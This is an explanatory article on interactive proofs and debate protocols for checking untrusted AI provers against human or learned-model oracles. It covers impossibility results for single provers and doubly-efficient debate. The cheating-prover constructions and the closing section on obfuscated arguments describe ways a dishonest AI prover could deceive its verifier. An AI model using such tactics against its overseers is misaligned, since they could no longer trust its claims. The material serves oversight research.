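# Interactive Proofs with Learned Oracles: Can Verification Extend to Functions a Model Has Learned?

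## The question and the concepts it rests on

An interactive proof is a procedure in which a weak, trusted party (the verifier) checks a claim from a powerful, untrusted party (the prover). The two exchange messages, with the verifier choosing some of its questions at random, and the verifier then accepts or rejects the claim. Computer scientists have studied interactive proofs since 1985, largely to check long computations without repeating them. More recently, AI safety researchers have applied them with an AI system as the prover and a person as the verifier. Human judgement then becomes part of the computation being checked, and the classical guarantees no longer apply. In 2026, several papers recovered these guarantees under extra assumptions. Researchers do not yet know whether the guarantees extend to judgement that a machine could learn or has already learned.

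The usual example is a legal contract. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, describe a language model that drafts a long contract, and developers who need to know whether the draft is good before they train the model on it. The draft is good only if a competent human judge would accept every passage. Even small errors matter, since companies and governments have lost millions over misplaced commas. But having a lawyer read the whole draft is expensive and produces only one training label. Suppose the draft has 2,000 passages, one of them bad, and the lawyer will answer only 20 questions. Asking about 20 passages picked at random would find the bad one 1% of the time. The model therefore has to supply some kind of evidence with the draft that makes 20 answers enough to judge all 2,000 passages.

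### Provers, verifiers and oracles

The lawyer in this example acts as an oracle, a function that a computation can query without seeing where the answers come from. The computation around the oracle is easy to write down. It asks the lawyer about each passage in turn and outputs 1 if every answer is yes. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) models such computations as circuits, networks of AND, OR and NOT gates with extra gates that call the oracle. If C is the circuit, O the oracle and x the contract, the prover claims that Cᴼ(x) = 1.

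Queries are adaptive when one depends on the answer to another. For example, if the lawyer's reading of "delivery" in clause 2 determines what to ask about the deadline in clause 9, a wrong answer about clause 2 also leads to the wrong question about clause 9. A protocol's query complexity is the number of oracle questions the verifier asks. In the lawyer example above, it can be at most 20, and in general Chen and colleagues require it to grow more slowly than the number of oracle calls in the computation.

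A useful protocol needs two properties, completeness and soundness, and both can be shown with an example that has no oracle. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, starts from a test that Freivalds published in 1977. The prover hands over an n × n table C and claims that it is the product of two matrices A and B. Computing that product by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. The verifier instead works in a finite field, such as the integers modulo a prime p, where one can add, subtract, multiply and divide as usual. It picks a random r from the field, forms the column x = (1, r, r², …, rⁿ⁻¹), and compares Cx with A(Bx), which takes about 3n² multiplications. Completeness means that true claims can pass, and here the two columns agree for every r if C is the true product. Soundness means that false claims fail with high probability, whatever the prover does.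 If even one entry of C is wrong, the columns agree for at most n − 1 of the p possible values of r, so the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − (n − 1)/p. For n = 1,000 and a prime just above a million, the verifier does about three million multiplications instead of a billion, and accepts a false product with probability less than one in a thousand. The formal definition requires only that each kind of error have probability at most 1/3, since repeating the protocol makes errors less likely.

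That calculation holds however much computing power the prover has, and theorists reserve the word "proof" for protocols with this property. A protocol is called an argument if it is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Convincing evidence for a false claim may exist, but finding it would take an infeasible amount of computation. A protocol that relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns long inputs into short strings, is typically an argument, because a prover with unlimited time could find two inputs with the same hash and use them to deceive the verifier.

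Many arguments use a hash function to build a commitment, a short string that binds the prover to a long object (here, the full list of 2,000 questions and answers) before it learns which entries the verifier will inspect. The prover hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single string remains, which it sends to the verifier. To open an entry later, the prover reveals it and the few hashes that connect it to the string, and the verifier recomputes the chain. To open the same entry in two different ways, the prover would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

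The prover and the verifier both need to be efficient. In one of the classical protocols that Thaler describes, a prover convinces a verifier of the number of ways to make a logical formula with n variables true, which takes the prover more than 2ⁿ steps. No AI system could do this for long formulas. In a doubly-efficient protocol, an honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier does far less work than the computation itself. Thaler's example is counting the triangles in a network of n points. The prover can run in about n³ steps, as many as the obvious algorithm needs without any proof, and the verifier in about n², roughly the time it takes to read the input.

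A result about proof systems relativises if it remains true when every party has access to the same arbitrary oracle. The best-known theorem about interactive proofs, IP = PSPACE, does not relativise. According to this theorem, a single prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the outcome of any computation that uses a polynomial amount of memory, even one that runs for exponential time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem is false once the computation may consult a black box. The lawyer is a black box, so the theorem does not apply to the contract. Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, which holds that an interactive proof result must relativise to matter for AI safety.

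### From formulas to polynomials

The reason for the failure lies in a technique with the name of arithmetisation, which replaces a logical formula with a polynomial. Take a payment clause: the buyer must pay if the supplier is not in default (x₁ = 0), the invoice is valid (x₂ = 1), and either the goods have arrived (x₃ = 1) or the buyer has waived delivery (x₄ = 1). As a formula this is

(NOT x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄),

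with three gates, two ANDs and an OR; the NOT belongs to the variable. Thaler gives the replacement rules. NOT y becomes 1 − y, y AND z becomes the product yz, and y OR z becomes y + z − yz. The clause turns into

g(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = (1 − x₁) · x₂ · (x₃ + x₄ − x₃x₄).

The polynomial g agrees with the formula when every input is 0 or 1. If there is no default, the invoice is valid, the goods were delivered and there is no waiver, then g(0, 1, 1, 0) = 1 and payment is due. If the supplier is in default and the other inputs stay the same, then g(1, 1, 1, 0) = 0 and payment is not due. But g is also defined for inputs the formula doesn't cover. For example, g(3, 5, 2, 7) = 6 modulo 11.

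That number has no legal meaning, but it is useful because two different one-variable polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d points. (Their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, which has at most d roots.) Thaler gives the example of the lists (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0), which differ in one entry out of three. Read as coefficients modulo 11, they give the polynomials 2 + x + x² and 2 + x, which agree only at x = 0 and differ at the other ten points. Because a small difference between the lists becomes a difference at almost every point, a verifier that checks one random point will probably detect it. In a field of p elements, the chance of missing it is at most d/p, which a large enough field makes as small as needed. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma gives the same bound for polynomials in several variables, with d as the total degree. The test for matrix products works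 for the same reason, since each entry of Cx is a polynomial in r.

The OR gate can be replaced with a call to the lawyer, O(x₃, x₄), who decides whether these facts amount to delivery under the contract. The lawyer can answer for the four combinations of 0 and 1 but not for x₃ = 2 and x₄ = 7, so the verifier cannot evaluate the new expression at a random point of the field. A suitable polynomial exists, since Thaler proves that every function on v bits has exactly one extension to the field with degree at most 1 in each variable. But it is hard to evaluate, because a single value away from the 0s and 1s generally depends on all 2ᵛ of the oracle's answers, or about 10³⁰ for a question 100 bits long.

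### What "learnable" could mean

An arbitrary oracle defeats arithmetisation because its answers at some inputs reveal nothing about its answers at others. Learning theory studies functions whose values at some inputs do give information about their values at others. The standard definition is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) credits to a 1984 paper by Valiant. A learner receives examples of an unknown function f from a fixed class of yes-or-no functions. Each example is an input x, drawn at random from an unknown distribution, together with its label f(x). With probability at least 1 − δ over the examples, the learner must output a function h that disagrees with f on at most a fraction α of inputs from the same distribution. The class is PAC learnable if some learner can do this for every f in the class and every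 distribution, using a number of examples that grows only modestly as α and δ shrink.

Suppose the lawyer accepts a payment deadline whenever it is at most t days, where only the lawyer knows t. The learner can guess that t is the longest deadline it has seen the lawyer accept. It then errs only on deadlines between its guess and the true t, and about (1/α) ln(1/δ) examples are enough to keep its error to at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, 300 examples give an error of at most 1% (the "approximately") with 95% confidence (the "probably").

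A learner with membership queries chooses inputs and asks for their labels. If t lies between 1 and 128, the learner can find it exactly with seven queries, each halving the range. A verifier queries an oracle in the same way, so this version of learning is the closest to interactive proofs. One-variable polynomials of degree d are also learnable this way, since d + 1 values determine all the coefficients. A verifier that could make d + 1 queries would learn such an oracle and then treat the rest as an ordinary computation. A special protocol is of interest when it needs far fewer queries than learning would.

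The number of random examples needed for PAC learning depends mainly on the class's VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, and grows roughly in proportion to it. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which members of the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. It is 1 for the deadline rules, because a threshold that accepts 60 days must also accept 30, and the same holds for any two inputs. For the class of all functions on n-bit questions it is 2ⁿ, so an arbitrary oracle cannot be learned from a modest number of examples. The VC dimension does not measure the learner's computing time.

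A class of functions can be easy to learn and still lack the property that made polynomials convenient, which is a large distance. The distance of a class is the smallest fraction of inputs on which two different members disagree. For one-variable polynomials of degree at most d over a field of p elements, the distance is 1 − d/p, which is close to 1 when the field is large. The deadline rules are very easy to learn, but the rules t = 30 and t = 31 disagree on only one deadline out of 128, so a random spot check would usually miss the difference.

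### Where the question comes from, and three ways to read it

The question goes back to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen et al., International Conference on Machine Learning, July 2026). Chen and colleagues use the word "learnable" twice, both times in quotation marks and without defining it. In the introduction, they describe their protocol for low-degree oracles, whose answers are values of a low-degree polynomial, as a first step towards oracles that a simple class of machine-learning models could learn. In the conclusion, they ask which other natural assumptions on the computation or the oracle would suffice, and suggest "a broader class of 'learnable' oracles."

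Their own leading example makes the word harder to pin down. They observe that any database, even the web, becomes a low-degree oracle through a standard extension to a finite field. But the class of all databases with N one-bit entries has VC dimension N, and nobody can learn an arbitrary one without reading more or less all of it. So an oracle can have low degree, in many variables, without belonging to a learnable class, and a "broader class" cannot just mean polynomials with a few more functions thrown in. At least three different questions fit the wording:

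- (a) The oracle O is a black box, but everyone knows that it belongs to a particular learnable class. Can a prover convince a verifier that Cᴼ(x) = 1 with few queries?
- (b) The oracle is a trained model M whose weights are available. Can a prover convince a verifier that Cᴹ(x) = 1 at reasonable cost?
- (c) A trained model M stands in for a target T, such as the lawyer's judgement. Can a prover convince a verifier that Cᵀ(x) = 1 when most of the answers come from M?

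Reading (a) is a question in complexity theory, and probably the closest to what Chen and colleagues meant, since a "model class" is a set of functions known in advance. The protocol's guarantee depends on the promise that the function belongs to this class, so if the lawyer's rule for deadlines is not a threshold, a protocol designed for thresholds guarantees nothing.

Under (b) there is, strictly speaking, no oracle left. A neural network with known weights is a long sequence of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so anyone can write it into the circuit, and the classical theorems apply again. The main remaining difficulty is the amount of computation required. However, the proof only establishes facts about the model. Even a flawless proof that M approves all 2,000 passages doesn't show that the lawyer would approve them.

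Reading (c) is the one that matters for the contract, and it is the hardest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues already rely on predictions for half of their scheme. When one of their AI systems queries the oracle during training, it uses knowledge it has picked up to predict what a human would answer, while the verifier's queries go to human raters. If the verifier also used predictions, M's errors would enter the check itself. A PAC guarantee limits those errors on average over inputs from some distribution, but the prover wrote the contract and so helped choose the inputs.

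### The answers on offer

The answer is no for a single prover and an arbitrary oracle. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) prove in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no short argument can cover all computations that query a random function, even if the prover and verifier interact and soundness only has to hold against provers with limited computing power. Each positive answer adds an assumption.

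Brown-Cohen and colleagues add a second prover that competes with the first, and show that a constant number of human judgements is then enough if one of the two is honest. Chen and colleagues keep one prover and assume instead that the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The verifier can then rely on spot checks. In their other proposal, the computation need not be robust, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial that the parties can query anywhere in the field. The verifier then needs only one query.

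Another answer is to have the oracle sign its replies so that the prover cannot forge them. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) and *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) both favour this where a party can hold the signing key, such as a physician, a laboratory or trusted hardware that runs a model.

For models with known weights, cryptographers have built proofs that a network produced a given output. Chiesa and colleagues trace this work from convolutional networks (an older design, mostly for images) to large language models. For models that stand in for something else, the nearest existing theory is PAC verification, due to Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) summarises it as a prover showing that a learned model is probably approximately correct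 for a given distribution and class of functions.

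## Why one prover fails when the oracle is arbitrary

Suppose a computation makes 1,000 yes-or-no queries to the oracle and outputs the parity of the answers, which is 1 if the number of yeses is odd and 0 if it is even. The prover claims that the output is 1. The verifier may make 100 of these queries itself and exchange any number of messages with the prover.

Let f be an oracle for which the claim is true, and suppose an honest prover always convinces the verifier of it. Pick one of the 1,000 questions at random and flip its answer. The new oracle f′ agrees with f on the other 999 questions, but the number of yeses has changed by one, so the claim is false. When the oracle is f′, a cheating prover can run the honest prover's strategy for f by reversing the oracle's answer to the flipped question. The verifier sees a difference only if it asks the oracle that question. The prover's messages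 don't depend on which question was flipped, so the verifier's 100 questions include it with probability at most 10%. The verifier therefore accepts the false claim with probability at least 90%.

More generally, if the verifier asks v of the t questions and the honest prover succeeds with probability c, the cheating prover succeeds with probability at least c − v/t. With the usual limit of 1/3 on each kind of error, v must be at least t/3, which is 334 questions here. A verifier that always accepts true claims and accepts false ones at most 1% of the time needs 990. A spot check achieves this. The prover writes out all 1,000 answers, and the verifier checks that their parity is 1 and compares 990 random entries with the oracle. If the claim is false, any list with parity 1 has at least one wrong entry, and the verifier finds one with probability at least 99%. So for parity, no protocol beats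 a spot check, and a reliable spot check has to cover nearly all the entries.

### Why more rounds and cryptography do not help

Extra rounds let the verifier question the prover more, but in every round the cheating prover replies as an honest prover would if the oracle were f, so its replies contain no hint about where f and f′ differ. The verifier can use each reply to choose its next question to the oracle, but it still asks the oracle only 100 questions in total.

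A commitment doesn't help either, because it only stops the prover from changing its answers later. The cheating prover can commit to the list with one wrong answer and then open every entry as committed.

Assuming that the prover has limited computing power doesn't help either. The cheating prover does the same work as the honest prover plus, at most, one pass through the 1,000 questions to determine which false claim to make. Any limit strict enough to stop it would in practice stop the honest prover too. An oracle that signs its answers does block the attack. Barbara and colleagues list signed oracles among the models in which cryptographers have built short arguments for computations that query the oracle.

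### From one bad oracle to almost all of them

In the first oracle result of this kind, Fortnow and Sipser constructed an oracle in 1986 relative to which some problem in coNP has no interactive proof, as Fortnow recounts in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*. (coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short certificates, such as whether a formula is false under every assignment.) The result led them to conjecture that the same holds without an oracle. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan disproved this in 1989 by giving interactive proofs for every problem in coNP, and IP = PSPACE followed soon after.

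Chang, Chor and colleagues (1994), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, showed that a single prover fails with typical oracles, not just with ones built to make it fail. If a coin toss decides the oracle's answer to every possible question, then with probability 1 a single prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of strictly less than a machine with polynomial memory can compute. The hard problem is again parity, this time of the answers to all 2ⁿ questions of length n. A machine can compute it with little memory by going through the questions one at a time and keeping only the current question and one bit, but a polynomial-time verifier can ask only a share of them that shrinks toward zero as n grows.

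For any verifier, Chang and colleagues group the oracles into pairs that differ on one question. Switching from one oracle in a pair to the other lowers the verifier's probability of accepting by at most the probability that it asks that question. If it correctly accepts for one oracle with probability above 2/3, and asks the question with probability below 1/3, it wrongly accepts for the other with probability above 1/3. The verifier therefore errs on more than a third of all oracles at each large enough length n. The chance that it is right at i successive, widely spaced lengths is at most (2/3)ⁱ, which tends to zero. There are only countably many verifiers, so with probability 1 none of them works.

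The result extends to several provers who cooperate but cannot talk to each other, which without an oracle is a much stronger arrangement than a single prover. So adding provers is not enough in itself. (Provers who compete are a different matter.)

The same paper shows that one prover suffices for everything in PSPACE, relative to every oracle, if the gap between 2/3 and 1/3 is relaxed so that the verifier only has to accept true claims with probability above 1/2 and false ones with probability below 1/2, by however small a margin. In the protocol for the 1,000 answers, the prover states the parity of each half. The verifier checks that the two parities add up to the claim, tosses a coin to choose a half, and repeats. After ten halvings one question is left, and the verifier puts it to the oracle. Whenever a claim is false, at least one of the parities stated for its halves is also false,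 so the verifier follows the error to the end with probability at least 1/1,024. The single query therefore provides some evidence, but very little. To guarantee a 2/3 chance of catching a false claim, the verifier would have to repeat the protocol about 1,125 times, which takes more queries than asking all 1,000 questions.

### Proofs on paper, and then arguments

Chang and colleagues compare a polynomial number of queries with an exponential number. The computations that matter for a contract are far shorter, and for one that takes t steps, a verifier that asked √t questions instead of t would be a great success. Chiesa and Liu (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds*, ruled out even modest savings for probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs), in which the prover writes out a long proof in advance and the verifier reads a few randomly chosen places.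 Without an oracle, the verifier can read a constant number of places, and its running time grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length (apart from the time to read the input). Chiesa and Liu prove that, relative to a random oracle, some t-step computations have no PCP whose verifier runs in o(t) time, meaning time that grows more slowly than t.

This also covers interactive proofs, because writing down the prover's reply to every possible sequence of messages from the verifier turns an interactive proof into an enormous PCP. The verifier looks up the replies it needs, and its running time and oracle queries stay the same.

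Chiesa and Liu had a practical reason to ask whether PCPs relativise. Proving a computation that applies a hash function n times normally takes work roughly proportional to n times the size of the hash function's circuit. If PCPs relativised, the prover could treat the hash function as an oracle and avoid the work of proving its inner workings. Their theorem is evidence that cryptographers cannot avoid designing hash functions to suit their proof systems. For computations that search for a hidden solution, the negative result holds even when the oracle is not perfectly random, as long as its distribution is within 1/(3e), or about 12%, of uniform in statistical distance.

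These results did not rule out arguments. A PCP fails if a convincing false proof exists, whereas an argument fails only if an efficient prover can find one. Barbara and colleagues point out that for oracles that are random low-degree polynomials, PCPs are impossible but short arguments exist under a standard cryptographic assumption. Random oracles therefore needed a separate proof, which Barbara and colleagues gave in a 2024 paper that appeared at the Theory of Cryptography Conference in December 2025. They prove that some t-step computations with a random oracle have no argument in which the verifier makes o(t) oracle queries. This holds even if the argument is as long as the computation or longer, the verifier has unlimited running time, the two parties interact, and soundness is required only against polynomial-time provers.

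### The cheating prover in detail

Barbara and colleagues use a computation that outputs several parities. For example, with 1,000 questions and ten output bits, each bit is the parity of a block of 100 answers. Their proof turns the opening example into an attack on any proposed argument system.

1. Choose an oracle f at random and let y be its ten parities. The claim "the output is y" is true for f, so an honest prover with access to f produces an argument π that the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the completeness error.
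2. Choose one of the 1,000 questions, q, at random, and let f′ be f with the answer to q flipped. The parity of one block changes, so y is a false claim about f′. Every f′ comes from exactly one f for a given q, so f′ is as random as f.
3. Give the cheating prover access to f′ and tell it q. It asks all 1,000 questions, flips the answer to q, and so obtains y. It then runs the honest prover on the claim y, flipping the answer to q whenever the honest prover asks for it. Two flips cancel, so the honest prover runs exactly as it would with f and outputs the same π.
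4. The verifier receives y and π and puts its own questions to f′. It behaves as it did in step 1 unless it asks q. If it asks at most v questions, then at most v/p of the 1,000 questions can each have probability p or more of coming up, and q usually lies outside that group.

The verifier therefore accepts the false claim with probability at least (1 − α)(1 − v/(pt))(1 − p), for any threshold p. With α = 0, v = 100 and p = 0.3, this comes to 47%. The bound is loose, since the direct count at the start of the section gave 90%, but it still exceeds the permitted third. As v/t shrinks, p can shrink too, and the bound approaches 1 − α.

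Step 2 deals with a difficulty that earlier proofs did not face. The standard definition lets an argument fail on some oracles as long as it rarely fails for an oracle chosen at random, so an attack that works only on a few unusual oracles would not show that the argument violates the definition. This attack works on typical oracles because f′ is itself a random oracle. Step 3 shows that a prover with limited power can carry out the attack, which needs t oracle queries and about t steps more than honest proving. In the interactive version, the cheating prover keeps the simulation running through all the rounds.

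A companion theorem concerns claims that a solution exists. Suppose the prover claims that at least one of 2ᵗ possible contracts has t passages, all of which the lawyer would accept. The prover can send the contract itself, which takes t bits. Barbara and colleagues prove that, with a random oracle, the prover cannot use substantially fewer bits, even if the verifier can ask polynomially many questions. There are only 2ᵒ⁽ᵗ⁾ arguments of length o(t). Across all of them, the verifier could ask about only a vanishing fraction of the 2ᵗ contracts, so a short argument can't direct it to the right one.

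### Why IP = PSPACE does not rescue the case

Without an oracle, one prover can prove the parity of 1,000 answers while the verifier does very little work. Suppose the answers come from a known formula. Each question gets a ten-bit number, and 24 dummy questions with the answer no bring the total to 1,024. Arithmetisation turns the formula into a polynomial g in ten variables over a large finite field, and the number of yeses is the sum of g over all 1,024 combinations of 0s and 1s. Suppose the prover claims this sum is 517.

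The prover sends a polynomial s(X), which it gets by leaving the first variable as X and summing g over the other nine. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 517. It then picks a random field element r₁, and the prover has to show that s(r₁) is the correct sum when the first variable equals r₁. If 517 is wrong, the prover can pass the check only by sending a wrong polynomial. A wrong polynomial agrees with the right one at only a few points, so the new claim is almost certainly wrong too. After ten such rounds, the only claim left is about the value of g(r₁, …, r₁₀), which the verifier computes from the formula. This procedure, the sum-check protocol, is the core of the proof that IP = PSPACE.

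When the answers come from an oracle, the last step fails, because r₁ to r₁₀ are random field elements and the oracle has no answers there. A small case shows what the verifier loses. Suppose a lawyer answers the questions 00, 01, 10 and 11 with 1, 0, 1 and 1. The extension with degree at most 1 in each variable is g(x, y) = 1 − y + xy, and modulo 11 its value at (3, 5) is 0. If the lawyer's second answer flips to 1, the extension becomes the constant 1, and so does its value at (3, 5). One value at a random point is therefore enough to expose a single flipped answer, which is exactly what the verifier in the parity example could not do. But modulo 11 that value equals

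8·O(00) + 1·O(01) + 10·O(10) + 4·O(11),

and every coefficient is nonzero. To compute it, the verifier needs all four answers, or all 1,000 in the larger case. The prover can compute the value, but a cheating prover would compute it from its altered list. Asking the lawyer to guess doesn't help, since the guess would have to fit all the lawyer's other answers.

Complexity theorists have disagreed about whether this algebra is why IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Arora, Impagliazzo and Vazirani proposed local checkability instead, meaning that a verifier can confirm that a computation ran correctly by looking at small pieces of its record. Fortnow argues that local checkability survives an oracle if machines have a reasonable way to consult it. He also proves that IP = PSPACE holds relative to algebraic extensions of arbitrarily complicated problems. This is good evidence for the algebraic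 explanation, since the theorem holds again once the oracle can answer at field points. For ordinary oracles, the theorem of Chang and colleagues rules out every protocol, so a better proof technique could not close the gap.

### What the negative result relies on

These theorems show that no protocol with few queries can be sound for every oracle, or even for most. They don't rule out checking a computation that consults a lawyer, since a lawyer's judgement is not a random function. But anyone who proposes a protocol with few queries must say what is special about the oracle or the computation.

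How easily a verifier could learn the oracle seems to matter a great deal. Chiesa and Liu note that an ordinary proof may be enough once the verifier has learned it. A random oracle is the opposite case, because 999 of its answers carry no information about the thousandth. Nobody has a general criterion for oracles between these extremes, and Barbara and colleagues list finding a necessary and sufficient condition as an open problem.

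The flipped-answer attack shows where to look, because it needs two conditions to both hold. Two possible oracles must be able to differ in a single place, which could be almost any place the computation consults, and the output must depend on the answer there. The contract from the previous section meets both conditions if the lawyer is an arbitrary oracle, since one bad passage among 2,000 reverses the verdict.

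A positive result for a single prover with unsigned answers has to remove one of these conditions, and each of Chen and colleagues' two assumptions does so. Robustness removes the dependence on single answers, while low degree removes the nearby oracle that a cheating prover could imitate, because changing one value of a low-degree polynomial over a large field produces a function that no longer has low degree.

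## The case for two competing provers

In the halving protocol for the parity of 1,000 answers, a coin toss chose which half to pursue, so the verifier might have only a 1/1,024 chance of tracing a false claim to a wrong answer. Suppose a second prover, who wants the first to lose, chooses the half instead. If the claim is false, an opponent who knows the answers picks a half whose stated parity is false each time. After ten halvings one false answer remains, the verifier checks it with the oracle, and the first prover loses. If the claim is true and the first prover is honest, every stated parity is true, so the opponent has no false half to pick. The verifier can now decide the claim with certainty using one query, whereas with a single prover it needed 990 queries to reduce the error to 1%.

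The flipped-answer attack fails here because the opponent's messages depend on the oracle, so an honest opponent can point to the answer that changed. The argument uses no property of the oracle, which is the main attraction of debate for learned oracles. A protocol that works for every oracle also works for one that a machine could learn, so nobody has to specify the learnable class or show that the lawyer's judgement belongs to it.

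### Why people count as oracles

The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute argues that this generality is necessary because we can ask a person questions but cannot write the person down as a circuit. A useful protocol must therefore relativise.

The team calls this rule a heuristic and has no exact definition of a "non-relativising result". Someone may find an application that breaks the rule, which the team would welcome, because techniques that don't relativise are often stronger. The rule is meant for messy tasks in which something like a human does the checking, and other techniques become available when the verifier is an explicit program. It is also only a necessary condition. An oracle that all parties share represents human intuition and its limits, but not the limits of the machines.

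Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and proved that DEBATE = PSPACE, meaning that two competing provers with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time verifier of exactly the claims in PSPACE. To prove this, one can rewrite any PSPACE problem as a question of the form "is there an x₁ such that for every y₁ there is an x₂ such that for every y₂ … the formula φ is true?" This is a game in which one prover picks the x's to try to make φ true, and the other picks the y's to try to make it false. The answer is yes exactly when the first prover has a winning strategy. The verifier waits until the provers have chosen all the values and then evaluates φ once. If φ contains calls to the lawyer, the verifier makes them only on ordinary inputs of 0s and 1s, never on field elements, so the proof holds relative to any oracle.

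*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of such a debate the judge has to read. One prover writes down the value of every gate in a circuit, and the other gives the address of a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the address and the values of the gate and its two inputs, which takes log₂(s) + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates, or 43 bits for a trillion gates. No protocol can use fewer than log₂(n) bits if the result depends on all n bits of the input, because a judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the bits already read, can reach at most about 2ˡ places. These results assume provers with unlimited computing power and a function that everyone knows. The paper lists the effect of queries to human values as an open problem.

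### Doubly-efficient debate

Provers with unlimited computing power are a poor model of AI systems. In doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 proposal by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, the honest prover has to manage in polynomial time, while the dishonest one may still use unlimited computation. Take a computation of T steps, each of which a human could judge, such as the review of the contract:

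1. Prover A writes out the whole computation, with every question to the lawyer, the answer and every intermediate result.
2. Prover B names one step that doesn't follow from the entries it depends on, or accepts the record.
3. The verifier looks up only that step. If it is a question to the lawyer, the verifier asks the lawyer. Otherwise the verifier applies the rule for that step itself. A loses if the step is wrong, and B loses if it is right.

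In the contract example, A submits 2,000 approvals, B names passage 1,374, and the lawyer reads only that passage. The method also works when queries are adaptive. If a wrong answer about "delivery" in clause 2 led A to ask the wrong question about clause 9, B names clause 2. A false result always leaves at least one wrong step in the record, and a correct record has none, so the honest side wins whatever the other side does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that each honest prover needs about T log T steps and that the number of human judgements stays constant as T grows.

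This version relies on cross-examination. The verifier reads only selected parts of the record, and the parties can question separate copies of a prover that have not seen the rest of the debate, so a copy cannot adjust its answer to fit what the others have said. Without cross-examination, A states the midpoint of the computation and B picks a half, as in the parity example, and the verifier's work grows with the memory the computation uses.

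Human judges are also inconsistent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this with an oracle that has a fixed probability of answering yes to each question. A states that probability, and the two provers then draw the answer together. Each supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the answer is yes if the fractional part of their sum is at most A's stated probability. If either prover picks its number at random, the other can't bias the draw. B can stop the debate at any step where it disputes A's probability, and human raters are then used to check it. In one example, A reviews studies of caffeine and learning and predicts that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If B objects, the verifier polls raters to see whether that figure is about right.

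A poll can miss small errors in these probabilities, and those errors can add up over T steps. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if no answer's probability shifts by more than δ, the probability that the output is 1 shifts by less than Kδ. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the protocol saves work only if K is well below √T.

The contract fails this condition. A good contract should pass with probability at least 2/3, and it passes only if all 2,000 answers are yes. Lowering each approval probability by a tiny δ then lowers the chance of passing by roughly 1,333δ or more. So K is at least 1,333, and K² is over 1.7 million, for a contract of 2,000 passages. There is a repair, which is to have the computation ask each question many times and take the majority answer. If the lawyer leans clearly one way on every passage and repeated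 answers are independent, K falls to a small constant, and the extra answers cost only predictions by the provers. Even then the constant is large. With the numbers in the published protocol, K = 1 calls for about 20 million samples from the raters. (A version that the authors formalised in the proof-checking language Lean uses different constants.)

### Where a learned model enters

The honest prover's T log T steps include predicting the lawyer's answers to thousands of questions. If A's errors are independent, it needs an error rate below about one in 5,000 to have a 2/3 chance of answering 2,000 questions without a mistake. At higher error rates, an honest A will often lose to an opponent who finds a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether provers could work with an oracle that is only approximately correct.

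The verifier may also query a learned model. Developers commonly train a reward model on a limited sample of human ratings and then use it in place of the raters. The debate is then about the model's judgement rather than the lawyer's. After training, the debate runs without human participants, and users trust A's output as long as B raises no objection. So the theorem covers a learned oracle, whether O is the lawyer or the model, but only if the provers and the verifier all consult the same function.

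How the provers come to know the judge is a separate problem. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) is among the first papers to study it. In its model, the debaters know only that the judge belongs to a given class of possible judges. In each round they receive a new question, one debater proposes an answer, the two exchange arguments, and they learn the judge's verdict but never the true answer. Lechner and colleagues count a mistake whenever the proposed answer is wrong. They construct cases in which opposed debaters cannot learn at all, while cooperating debaters learn after a constant number of mistakes.

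They also find that each error by a judge can cause a learner to make several mistakes. For every constant d > 1, there is a class of judges for which the best deterministic learner makes d mistakes if all verdicts are correct, but proportional to dk mistakes if k verdicts are corrupted. A learner that sees the labels directly can keep its mistakes close to k in the long run. These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that real judges resemble them, but they show that a correct debate protocol can be a poor way to learn the oracle it depends on.

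### Machine intuition and obfuscated arguments

Doubly-efficient debate requires prover A to write out every step in a form that a human could judge. An AI system that has learned shortcuts from its training data may be unable to do this in a reasonable time. Suppose it reaches an answer in t steps, and spelling out each one for a human takes t more steps. The full record then has t² entries, or a trillion if t is a million.

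In 2024, two of the designers of doubly-efficient debate modelled this situation with two oracles, H for human judgement and D for the machines' trained intuition. Each can answer yes, no or "I don't know". D can answer every question that H can, and more. A long enough series of steps that humans can judge reproduces any answer from D.

Recursion is the natural way to save work. A writes the short record with its calls to D, B picks one suspicious call, and A writes out only that call in full, for a total of 2t steps. But this allows obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A can break an easy question into hard ones that even D cannot answer, and fill in its own answers. Both provers may know that one of these answers is wrong but be unable to tell which.

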